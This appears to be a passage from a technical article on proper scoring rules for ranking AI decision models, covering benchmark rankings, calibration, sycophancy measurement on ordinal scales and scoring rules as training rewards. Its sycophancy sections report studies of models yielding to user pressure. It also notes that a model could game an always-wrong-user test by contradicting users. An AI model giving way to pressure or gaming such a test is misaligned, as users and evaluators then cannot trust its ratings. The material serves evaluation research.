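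Jiang and colleagues prove that a large gap between the averages implies a large calibration error, but a small gap doesn't rule one out, since very different distributions can have the same average. The guaranteed minimum error they computed from the 100 labels was between 53% and 60% of each model's actual class-wise error.

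## How the choice of score changes model rankings

It is easy to invent forecasts on which the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS) disagree. The most direct evidence on how often they disagree about real models comes from *XDecideBench*, in which Šuppa and Kopčan ranked ten hosted typed decision models by both scores on two sets of graded questions. The first, BRIGHTER, consists of the four-level emotion ratings. The second, RTP-LX, combines the five-level toxicity rating with seven three-level questions about harms such as insults or violence, with all eight asked about each of 200 texts in 38 language varieties.

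Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing them on every pair of models (45 pairs for ten models). The rankings agree on a pair if both put the same model ahead. Tau is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

On BRIGHTER, tau is 0.87, which means that the two scores disagree on three pairs. All three are neighbours in the ranking:

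| Model | Developer | Brier skill | Rank by Brier | Rank by RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | Cloudflare | 0.167 | 1 | 2 |
| pplx-decider | Perplexity | 0.144 | 2 | 1 |
| Clef-flash | Cloudflare | 0.123 | 3 | 4 |
| d1 | Liquid AI | 0.118 | 4 | 3 |
| Mercury | Inception | 0.013 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | −0.096 | 6 | 6 |
| Kev-4B | Jared Palmer | −0.275 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision-1 | Microsoft | −0.375 | 8 | 7 |
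| Jev | TypeSafe AI | −0.428 | 9 | 9 |
| Solar | Upstage | −1.396 | 10 | 10 |

The top-ranked model changes, but Clef led by only 0.023, and Clef-flash and d1 were 0.005 apart. The swap near the bottom is harder to explain as a near-tie. Kev-4B leads Decision-1 by 0.100 on Brier skill, nearly three times the half-width of Kev-4B's 95% interval, but ranks behind it on the RPS.

On RTP-LX, tau falls to 0.64, and 8 of the 45 pairs of models swap order. Luna, fifth by Brier skill, trades places with d1, which was second, and Clef-flash drops from the top to third. The top six models by Brier skill lie between 0.071 and −0.022, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.05. These intervals overstate the uncertainty in comparing any two models, because the models answered the same texts and a hard text tends to lower all their scores. Even so, a different sample of texts might undo some of the eight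 swaps.

The larger disagreement is on the suite where seven of the eight questions have only three levels, even though a longer scale leaves more room for distance to matter. Three levels are enough for the two scores to rank forecasts differently. If the lowest level is true, a forecast of (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a Brier penalty of 0.32 and an RPS of 0.16, while (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has a Brier penalty of 0.26 and an RPS of 0.25. A model whose misplaced probability stays one level away therefore gains from a switch to the RPS, which may have lifted Luna.

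The choice of test questions changed the ranking of models more than the choice of score did. When models are ranked by Brier skill, the rankings on RTP-LX and Core12, the benchmark's main twelve-language suite, agree at a tau of only 0.33, with 15 pairs swapped. Within Core12, the rankings by Brier skill and by accuracy agree at a tau of 0.96, with one pair swapped. This suggests that a change of score makes little difference when models differ mainly in how many questions they get right. Core12 has no ordered options, so it doesn't test the RPS.

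### The reference forecast sets the weights

The Brier ranking used the base rates in each language as its reference, and the RPS ranking used a uniform forecast. The choice of reference wouldn't change the order of the models on a single set of cases, because every model's penalty is divided by the same number. But Šuppa and Kopčan averaged skill over languages, which gives more weight to languages where the reference forecast has a smaller penalty.

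The two invented models below answer three-level questions in two languages. Nearly all labels in the first language are at the lowest level, so forecasting the base rates is hard to beat there. A uniform forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.667 in both languages.

| Forecast | Penalty, language 1 | Penalty, language 2 | Average skill against uniform | Average skill against base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
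| Base rates | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Model B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks higher with one reference and Model B with the other, even though the score and the forecasts are the same. Some of the eight swaps on RTP-LX may therefore be unrelated to the distance between levels. Computing both skills against the same reference would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the reference.

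Base rates are also a demanding reference because they are computed from the labels of the test cases, and the models were not given those frequencies. Six of the ten models have negative Brier skill on RTP-LX and five on BRIGHTER, but a model can use much of the information in each text and still score below zero because it predicts too many toxic texts overall. The choice of reference matters little on Core12, where always forecasting the base rates gives a skill of only 0.013 against the uniform reference.

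### Missing answers and rounded ones

*XDecideBench* counts a refusal, or any answer it can't use, as a uniform forecast. Whether this is lenient depends on the reference. A refusal has zero skill against a uniform reference, so it scores better than a bad answer. Nine of the ten models scored below zero on AmericasNLI, a test of inference in ten indigenous languages of the Americas, so a model that refused every question would have come second. If the reference is the base rates, a refusal has negative skill whenever the labels are uneven. In language 1 above, its penalty would be 0.667, compared with 0.10 for the base rates.

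Solar came last, with a skill of 0.398, because of how missing answers were scored. Its interface rejects questions with more than 26 options, so its missing answers to all 6,000 Core12 questions that sort a request into one of 60 intents were counted as uniform. Without those questions it scores 0.497, and Kev-4B averages 0.453 on the same four remaining datasets, so Solar would move up to ninth. Šuppa and Kopčan report the 0.497 but don't rank Solar by it. Ranking it last seems too harsh for readers who need only five options, though right for those who need 60. Luna's 328 failures on RTP-LX make up about 0.5% of its answers, too few to explain its climb from fifth to second.

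Rounding also affects some models more than others. Jev and Luna both round to two decimals, and on BRIGHTER, 78% of Jev's answers and 97% of Luna's contain an exact zero. To keep the logarithmic score finite, the benchmark raises zeros to one in a million. If a level that Jev rounded to zero is the true one, Jev's penalty is 13.8. Another model that gives the same level a probability of 0.4%, and whose interface can report 0.004, gets a penalty of 5.5. One such case in every hundred raises Jev's average penalty by 0.08 relative to the other model's, entirely because of the interface. With a floor of 0.005, half a rounding step, Jev's penalty would be 5.3, slightly better than the other model's. An evaluator could instead round every model's probabilities to two decimals, which treats the models alike but discards information. Rounding barely affects the Brier score, which the benchmark uses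 for its rankings.

### Calibrated judges and accurate ones

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked decision models and language-model judges which of two responses was better, and recorded the probability that each gave to its choice. These are the results for the eight that he ran on all four pairwise benchmarks and for which he gives both expected calibration error (ECE) and a Brier score:

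| Judge | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 0.038 | 0.126 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.056 | 0.160 |
| Kev-4B | 0.058 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 0.075 | 0.103 |
| Clef-flash | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| Clef | 0.132 | 0.179 |

ECE and the Brier score rank 8 of the 28 pairs of models in opposite orders, for a Kendall's tau of 0.43. Five of those pairs include GPT-5.6, which is sixth on ECE and first on the Brier score. It leads on the Brier score mainly because it picks the right response about three percentage points more often than Jev does. Its poor calibration has little effect because the Brier score squares the calibration gaps. A gap of 0.075 in every bin would add only 0.0056 to the score, and GPT-5.6 still leads Jev by 0.016.

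Subramanian concludes that several decision models are better calibrated than every language-model judge he tested, and the ECE figures support that. But GPT-5.6 without reasoning has a better Brier score than all six decision models in the table, so the calibration result doesn't rank the probabilities overall. For a developer who can recalibrate on labelled cases, the Brier score is the better guide here, because recalibration can correct GPT-5.6's miscalibration but can't make Jev more accurate.

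The same reversal occurs between the two judges that reasoned before answering. GPT-5.6 with reasoning has a lower ECE than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.038 against 0.087), but Opus has a slightly lower Brier score (0.061 against 0.068). These scores don't belong in the table because they cover about 1,540 calls, which matches the number for two of the four benchmarks, while the other judges' scores cover about 4,860. The gap between Opus and Jev therefore partly reflects different questions.

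### One parameter from Brier to squared error

Raising every distance in the distance form of the RPS to a power $\beta$ produces a family of scores, the energy scores:

$$S_\beta(p, y) = \sum_j p_j\,|j-y|^\beta - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,|i-j|^\beta .$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the RPS, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes half the Brier score. At $\beta = 2$ only the forecast's mean matters, and the penalty is its squared distance from the true level. The score is strictly proper below 2 but not at 2. Here are the five severity forecasts for the incident at level 4:

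| Forecast | Probabilities for levels 1 to 5 | β near 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Far | (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 1.96 |
| Scattered | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15) | 0.225 | 0.3375 | 0.5625 |
| Cautious | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Narrow | (0, 0, 0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |

As $\beta$ rises, Far falls from joint first to last and Cautious rises from fourth to first. Cautious overtakes Near at $\beta \approx 1.14$, so a small change from the RPS is enough to change the winner.

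Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, found the same kind of reversal for continuous quantities. They set up five artificial models that predict the height of a sine curve between −3 and 3, each claiming certainty:

| Model | Error | Rank at β = 0.2 | Rank at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.1 too high | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 too high between −0.2 and 0.2, otherwise exact | 1 | 4 |
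| C | Curve at 80% of its proper height | 4 | 3 |
| D | Curve shifted sideways by 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| E | Always 0 | 5 | 5 |

With $\beta = 0.2$, an error of 2 gets a penalty of 1.15 and an error of 0.1 gets 0.63, so the large error is penalized less than twice as much as the small one. B makes its error of 2 on a fifteenth of the range, so its average penalty is 0.08. With $\beta = 2$, the two penalties are 4 and 0.01, and B's average is 0.27. A overtakes B when $\beta$ is close to 1.

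The same study also fine-tuned versions of TabPFN, a model for predicting values in data tables, with different values of $\beta$. Their ranking depended on the $\beta$ used to score them, but the version trained at 0.5 was among the best at every scoring $\beta$.

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared a wider range of models on 101 datasets and again found that their ranking depended on the scoring rule. It also cites a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers in which rankings by the Brier and logarithmic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

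### When the choice matters

With only two levels, the Brier score and the RPS always rank models in the same order. With more levels, a model's average score is at least as good as a rival's under every proper score if the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies in every group of cases that received the same pair of forecasts from the two models. Real models seldom match the frequencies this closely, but a model that is much better informed than its rivals will usually rank first under any sensible score.

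The top models on a leaderboard are often close. *XDecideBench* could separate the leaders on Core12 only into coarse tiers. The first-placed model in such a group has probably had some luck with the questions, so its score overstates its quality. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies this "winner's curse" on language-model leaderboards, adds that the usual statistical approximations can fail when average scores are tied, which is also when luck has the most influence on which model ranks first. When two models are this close, they may change places under a different score simply by chance.

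If the gap between two models' scores is larger than chance would explain, whether the choice of score changes their order depends on the kinds of errors they make. The Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS) can rank the models differently when one model's errors are mostly near misses and the other's are spread across the scale. The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank them differently when one model is occasionally certain and wrong. Two models that make the same kinds of errors in different amounts will normally keep their order.

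The way an evaluator combines results from several test sets can matter as much as the scoring rule. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) drew many test sets from a normal distribution and compared the true distribution with one that was 15% too narrow. They used a proper score that assessed only the 99th percentile. With four observations per test set, the true model had the better mean score, but the narrow one ranked first in 91% of the sets. Most of these short test sets contained no extreme value, so the narrow model's lower 99th percentile scored better on them. With 100 observations per set, the true model also had the better average rank.

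A graded scale has the same problem when its top level is rare. For example, a benchmark might have ten incidents in each of many languages, with 5% of all incidents critical. One model always gives "critical" a probability of 5%, and another always gives it zero. About 60% of the languages will have no critical incident, and the second model scores better in all of them, so it has the higher win rate, but the first model has the better average Brier score. Corani and colleagues therefore recommend the mean score. They warn that medians and skill scores can fail in the same way on short test sets, since averaging ratios is not the same as averaging penalties.

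### What to fix before the run

Evaluators should choose the score first, based on what the probabilities are for, and tell model developers which score they chose. *ScoringBench* extends Gneiting's argument about point forecasts to whole distributions. A developer who doesn't know how a benchmark will weigh different errors may use limited training data to reduce the wrong ones.

A coarse answer scale can also make a weaker judge look as good as a stronger one. In one test, Subramanian had judges score 16 responses to each prompt and checked whether the top-scoring response was correct. When scoring from 1 to 6, Opus succeeded 67.3% of the time, the same rate as Kev-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, achieved with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. On average, 10 of the 16 responses tied for Opus's top score. When scoring from 1 to 100, Opus succeeded 90.7% of the time.

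An evaluator also has to choose the reference forecast, the way of averaging, the treatment of refusals and the floor for zeros, and each choice can move a model up or down the rankings. Šuppa and Kopčan give every score a signature that records these settings and the version of the test set, and they never rank scores with different signatures together. Other benchmarks could do the same with little effort.

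The intervals also depend on the unit of resampling. Each question appears in twelve languages, and a model that scores poorly on it in one language will probably score poorly in the others. Treating the languages as independent would have made the standard error of Jev's Core12 score 0.0037 instead of 0.0110, and many ties would have looked like clear wins.

When the score is chosen matters because an evaluator who has seen the results can pick the score that suits them. *XDecideBench* switched its main measure from accuracy to Brier skill on 8 October 2026, after most of the Core12 runs but before any requests were made on the other eight suites. The switch could hardly have helped anyone on Core12, since the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of models. The two graded suites, where the choice of score matters more, had not yet been run.

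## Measuring robustness to user pressure on an ordered scale

A user who dislikes a model's rating can object to it, and the model may give way without having learned anything new. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. To measure it, an evaluator can have the model rate the same case twice, once neutrally and once while a user pushes for a wrong level, and compare the two scores:

$$\Delta = S(p^{\text{pressed}}, y) - S(p^{\text{neutral}}, y).$$

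A positive $\Delta$ means that the pressure made the forecast worse, and a model with an average near zero looks robust. The size of $\Delta$ depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a scale has four levels, the true level is 1, and a user insists on level 4. Two models start from the same forecast and each move 0.4 of probability away from the true level:

| Forecast | Probabilities for levels 1 to 4 | Brier | Logarithmic | RPS |
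|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, neutral | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| First model, under pressure | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0) | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.65 |
| Second model, under pressure | (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.7) | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.77 |

The first model slipped by one level, and the second adopted the user's view. Only the ranked probability score (RPS) distinguishes these changes, rising by 0.48 for the first model and 1.60 for the second.

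*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) measures movement without assuming equal steps between levels. Its score is the probability that a rating under pressure is closer to the user's side than a neutral rating is, minus the probability that it is farther away. The slip gets 0.36 and the reversal 0.71. This measure doesn't need a true level, but it stops reflecting distance once every rating under pressure is closer to the user's side than every neutral rating. A model that goes from certainty about level 1 to certainty about level 2 gets the maximum of 1, as does one that goes from certainty about level 1 to certainty about level 4.

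A score difference is meaningful only if both forecasts are about the same thing. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, scored the estimated probability that a model's own answer was right, with and without a user's suggestion. When every suggestion was wrong, four models became 21 to 45 percentage points less accurate at forecasting how conversations would end, but the Brier scores of the probability estimates improved by 0.07 to 0.10. Errors are easier to predict when a model is nearly always wrong. Always forecasting the average accuracy gets a one-term Brier score of 0.24 if that average is 60%, and 0.16 if it is 20%. Scoring the distribution over levels avoids this problem, because the true level doesn't change when the model changes its answer.

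### Pressure on 770 climate claims

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses the RPS to measure robustness to user pressure. The researchers took 770 claims from the Fourth and Fifth U.S. National Climate Assessments, in which experts attach a confidence label to each main finding. The experts had very high confidence in 172 of the claims, high in 415, medium in 170 and low in 13. The models had to pick the experts' label from four lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter.

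The study covered 19 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was tested under 16 conditions, which combined four amounts of context with four user settings. The smallest context was the claim alone, and the others added, in turn, a description of the evidence, the remaining research gaps, and the experts' explanation of their confidence. That explanation uses the same standard terms as the labels, so the full context can contain the answer. The user was neutral, stated a belief, questioned the rating, or said that researchers disagreed with it. The pressure was always toward the far end of the scale, which was "low" for claims labelled "high" or "very high" and "very high" for the rest.

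Given only the claim, Mistral-7B matched the experts' label 52.9% of the time in the neutral setting and 4.3% when the user appealed to authority. Qwen2.5-7B's match rate fell from 50.5% to 7.4% under the same pressure. Llama-3.1-8B's rate changed little when the user appealed to authority (31.8% to 28.3%), but fell to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating. The RPS also rose under the most damaging kinds of pressure, which means the models' predictions moved farther from the label on the scale.

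Larger models were not always more robust. Under authority pressure, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B got nothing right, while Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model in the study, was as accurate as it was without pressure. Qwen2.5-32B scored 36%, lower than Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters and scored 44.3%.

More context helped most models in the neutral setting, but its effect under authority pressure varied:

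| Accuracy under authority pressure | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Koneru and colleagues emphasize the research gaps, which lowered accuracy by nearly five points each for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that uncertainty presented on its own lets a model reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. This is plausible, since the user usually complained that the evidence was weak. But for Gemma-3-12B, the description of the evidence had already lowered accuracy by twice as much, and RPS got worse at both steps. The study gives no confidence intervals. If the conditions were independent, the difference between two of these accuracies would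 have a standard error of about two points, so the two- to three-point changes that the research gaps made for Mistral and Qwen could be due to chance.

### Robust or indifferent

When given only the claim, Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% both in the neutral setting and under authority pressure. On 770 claims that is 417 correct answers, two more than always answering "high" would get. Accuracy may have stayed the same because the model's answers depended on neither the claim nor the pressure. Koneru and colleagues conclude only that the model had limited sensitivity to this kind of pressure, and the accuracy doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Counting how often the model gave each answer would show whether it was repeating one label.

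Always answering "high" would also have beaten the neutral accuracy of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when they saw only the claim. Llama therefore had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss under authority pressure is weak evidence of robustness.

The RPS needs the same kind of yardstick. Suppose a forecaster gives every claim the base rates, (0.223, 0.539, 0.221, 0.017). Its cumulative probabilities are 0.223, 0.762 and 0.983, so its average RPS is

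$$0.223 \times 0.777 + 0.762 \times 0.238 + 0.983 \times 0.017 \approx 0.37 .$$

Always forecasting the base rates gives an RPS of 0.37, certainty about "high" gives 0.48, and a uniform forecast gives 0.50. All three get a $\Delta$ of zero under any pressure, even though none of them depends on the claim. As the section on calibration showed, a constant forecast can also be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not expose the base-rate forecast. An evaluator should therefore report the neutral and pressured scores alongside $\Delta$. A model whose RPS stays at 0.37 has shown only that it knows the base rates. A model whose RPS rises from 0.15 to 0.25 under pressure is less stable, but it is more useful even when pressured.

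Ranking models by $\Delta$ alone would also create a bad incentive. A model could improve its $\Delta$ by giving a worse neutral forecast, even though both underlying scores are proper.

A model can also exploit a test in which the user is always wrong. In the scheme that Koneru and colleagues describe, when the user says "low", the true label is high or very high, and when the user says "very high", it is medium or low. A program that always answered "high" in the first case and "medium" in the second would match the experts 76% of the time without reading a single claim. Qwen2.5-32B reached only 66.5% under authority pressure with the full context. If the program instead forecast the base rates in each case, its RPS would be 0.17. Nothing suggests that these models had learned to do this, but training on such a test could teach a model to contradict its users.

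### Giving the user a chance to be right

Both loopholes shrink if the user is sometimes right. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer after a wrong suggestion, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after a correct suggestion. The second rate minus the first is the model's selectivity. These are five of their ten models:

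| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

GPT-4o-mini abandons correct answers least often of the ten models, but five of the others are much more selective. SmolLM3-3B accepts every suggestion and scores zero for selectivity, as would a model that never changes its answer.

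GPT-4o-mini's 3.9% also makes it look more resistant than it is. It answered 79.1% of the questions correctly at first, but only 29.8% of the trials had a correct answer at first and also after doubt, an appeal to authority and a wrong suggestion. Doubt and appeals to authority must have overturned far more of its answers than the wrong suggestions did.

On an ordered scale, an evaluator could make the same comparison using the RPS, measuring how much the score improves when the user pushes towards the true level and how much it worsens when the user pushes away from it. Both changes would be zero for a model that ignores its input.

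Another check is to sort the answers by whether they were initially right. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) did this for factual questions in six languages in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B kept its answer under pressure in 35% of trials, and nearly a third of the answers it kept were wrong. GPT 5.4 mini kept its answer in 69% of trials, and about an eighth of those answers were wrong. A test that counts only changes of answer would credit both models for keeping their wrong answers.

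Training a model to resist user pressure can also make it ignore good reasons to change its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers when users objected. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a note with the evidence also fell, by 53.7 points. Training models both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

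When Guo and Cui told Gemma3-12B to resist pressure, its average movement towards the user's side fell by 9 points on a 0–100 scale, but the total amount of movement rose by 7 points because some answers now moved the opposite way. An average close to zero can therefore result from large changes in both directions.

### Certain, repeatable and wrong

Koneru and colleagues also measured how concentrated each forecast was. Their measure, ordinal variance, is the ordinary variance of the level numbers:

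$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (k - \mu)^2 p_k, \qquad \mu = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, p_k .$$

On a four-level scale with levels one unit apart, the variance of a forecast runs from 0, when all the probability is on one level, to 2.25, when it is split evenly between the two ends. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) warn that variance assumes equal steps between levels. They propose splitting the scale into yes-or-no questions and adding up the uncertainty of each. If each question asks whether the answer is at or below level $k$, and its uncertainty is measured by variance, the sum is $\sum_k F_k(1-F_k)$, where $F_k$ is the probability of a yes. This is the ranked probability score (RPS) that a forecaster expects when it reports its true probabilities.

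Neither version involves the true level, so neither can show whether a model resisted. In the four-level example, the variance falls from 0.45 to 0.29 when the first model slips, although its forecast gets worse. A model that switched from certainty about level 1 to certainty about level 4 would have a variance of zero both times. The climate study found confident failures of this kind:

| Model | Ordinal variance across conditions | Accuracy under authority pressure, claim only |
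|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.073–0.092 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.067–0.093 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.253–0.375 | 28.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.521–0.561 | 4.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.574–0.592 | 44.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.507–0.621 | 54.2% |

Gemma-3-4B was consistently confident and got every claim wrong under authority pressure. Mistral-7B's variance hardly changed while its accuracy fell sharply. The variance does describe how a model fails. An application that sends uncertain cases to a person might catch some of Mistral-7B's errors but would miss Gemma-3-4B's.

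Consistency between runs is equally poor evidence of robustness. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, asked Jev, Clef-flash and Perplexity's Decider which of two texts was funnier. When they repeated a request unchanged, the Decider switched its choice on 0.08% of pairs. When they swapped a note about which text most readers preferred, it switched on 40.4%, the highest rate of the three models.

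Reader feedback shifted ratings too. On a four-level humour scale, the Decider's average rating was 0.64 of a level higher with favourable feedback than with unfavourable feedback, and Jev's was 0.12 higher. On a five-level helpfulness scale, Jev's ratings shifted more, by 0.66 of a level compared with 0.41 for the Decider. The Decider's error on humour changed less than its ratings did. Compared with feedback that gave no verdict, favourable feedback increased its average error by about 0.14 of a level, and unfavourable feedback had little net effect.

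### How much depends on the prompt

The wording of the pressure can matter as much as the kind of pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which some objections name the answer the user wants and others only express doubt. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the question made one model give way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions.

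The three pressure prompts that Koneru and colleagues print all name a level and end with "Please rate it accordingly." Their study therefore compares three ways of demanding a particular rating, and cannot show the effect of doubt or authority alone. Some models may also have treated the last sentence as an order. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) found in 18 newer models that it matters whether the user is conversing or assigning a task. Their score is 0 if the belief expressed in a model's answer does not shift with the user's apparent belief, and 100 if it shifts as far as the user's, measured in log-odds. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and 19 when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. GLM-5.2 scored 28 in conversation and 70 when assigned such a task.

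These results suggest that pressure still affects models much newer than those in the climate study, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. But they concern single claims rather than graded scales, so they don't show whether newer models shift by one level or reverse their judgments. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

The climate study reports neither Brier nor logarithmic scores, so it doesn't establish that the RPS would rank models differently from other scores. In the cases Koneru and colleagues describe, the RPS mostly moved in the same direction as accuracy. The design may have limited any disagreement between the scores, because the user always argued for the far end of the scale. A model that gave in completely would therefore miss by two or three levels each time, with an average RPS of 2.24. If the user argued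 for a neighbouring level instead, a model that adopted the user's rating would have an average RPS of at most 1.00. This would also test the smaller disagreements that users often have with a rating. Running both kinds of pressure on the same claims and publishing all three scores would show whether the choice of score changes which models look robust.

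## Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. Scores here are penalties, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed.

In the group-relative form common for language models, the model answers each question several times. Response $i$ ends in a forecast, which earns a reward $R_i$ when the true level is known. Training subtracts the average reward of the $G$ responses in the group:

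$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j .$$

Researchers call $A_i$ the advantage. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The update covers the whole response, so it also reinforces the reasoning that led to a good forecast.

Suppose four responses give different probabilities that an incident is critical, and the reward is minus the one-term Brier score. The table shows each response's advantage:

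| Forecast | If critical | If not critical | Average if 60% of such incidents are critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.02 |

In any single case, the most extreme forecast on the right side gets the largest advantage. The accurate forecast of 0.6 does best only on average, over many similar incidents. A training method that changes how much each outcome counts in that average can therefore make a proper score favor an inaccurate forecast.

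### Rewarding only correct answers

A typed decision model has a probability for every option, so training can sample an answer from those probabilities and reward the model if it is right. The obvious reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives level $k$ probability $p_k$ and its true probability is $q_k$, the expected reward is $\sum_k q_k p_k$. This is the linear score, which is improper and rewards false certainty.

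Training pushes the judge that believed (0.40, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30) towards certainty about level 1, although level 1 is wrong 60% of the time. If the judge starts from that honest forecast, its average reward is 0.285. The average reward for level 1 is 0.40, so training raises that level's probability. The average for level 5 is 0.30, so its probability also rises slightly at first. Once the growth of level 1 lifts the judge's average reward above 0.30, level 1 gains at the expense of every other level.

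In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) expect this reward to cause overconfidence for the same reason. If the model instead writes its probabilities as text beside its answer, a reward for correctness doesn't depend on them, so training does nothing to keep them accurate.

### Correct minus stated probability

Subtracting the probability that the model gave its answer repairs the reward. Let $c_a$ be 1 if answer $a$ is right and 0 otherwise. The reward is

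$$r_a = c_a - p_a .$$

An answer given a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1 if it is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. If level $a$ is true with probability $q_a$ and the model gives it probability $p_a$, the average reward for answering $a$ is $q_a - p_a$. This is negative if the model overstates the probability of $a$, positive if it understates it, and zero if the two probabilities match, so training doesn't push an accurate model to change.

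The reward also has an exact link to the Brier score. Reinforcement learning moves the model's parameters along the gradient of $\ln p_a$, multiplied by the reward. Averaging over the answers that the model might draw gives

$$\sum_a p_a\, r_a\, \nabla \ln p_a = \sum_a r_a\, \nabla p_a ,$$

because $\nabla \ln p_a = \nabla p_a / p_a$, which cancels the $p_a$ in front. The Brier score $B$ is the sum of the squared rewards $r_a^2$ over all the answers, so its gradient is $\nabla B = -2\sum_a r_a \nabla p_a$. The average update is therefore $-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla B$, half the gradient of the Brier score, pointing downhill. Training on this reward therefore lowers the Brier score on average, although no single reward is a Brier score. Antunes and colleagues credit the observation to the developer of an open model built to imitate Jev. TypeSafe AI calls Jev's own training "reinforcement learning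 for calibrated decisions" but has not published the method.

Subtracting the group's average reward hardly affects this. In a group of $G$ responses, each response's reward counts for $1/G$ of the average that training subtracts from it, and the other responses are independent of it. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) note in *SanSi* that the expected gradient is therefore multiplied by $(G-1)/G$ and keeps its direction. With 32 responses per question, it shrinks by about 3%.

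The identity holds only because training treats each reward as a fixed number. An honest model's average reward is zero, but an underconfident model can average more. The judge above would average 0.021 if its forecast for every level were halfway between its belief and 0.2. Training doesn't push the model toward underconfidence, but a developer who picked the saved version with the highest average reward could end up with an underconfident one, so the Brier score is a safer way to choose.

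When the true level of every training case is known, a developer doesn't need reinforcement learning and can compute the gradient of the Brier score directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling answers, as Antunes and colleagues do. For graded questions, they add the ranked probability score (RPS) to the logarithmic score, but they leave open whether the RPS term helps. Reinforcement learning is useful when only the outcome of the chosen answer is visible. For example, an office that routes a letter to one unit may learn that the choice was wrong without learning which unit was right. It also helps when a model writes out its reasoning before the forecast, because the developer cannot differentiate through sampled text.

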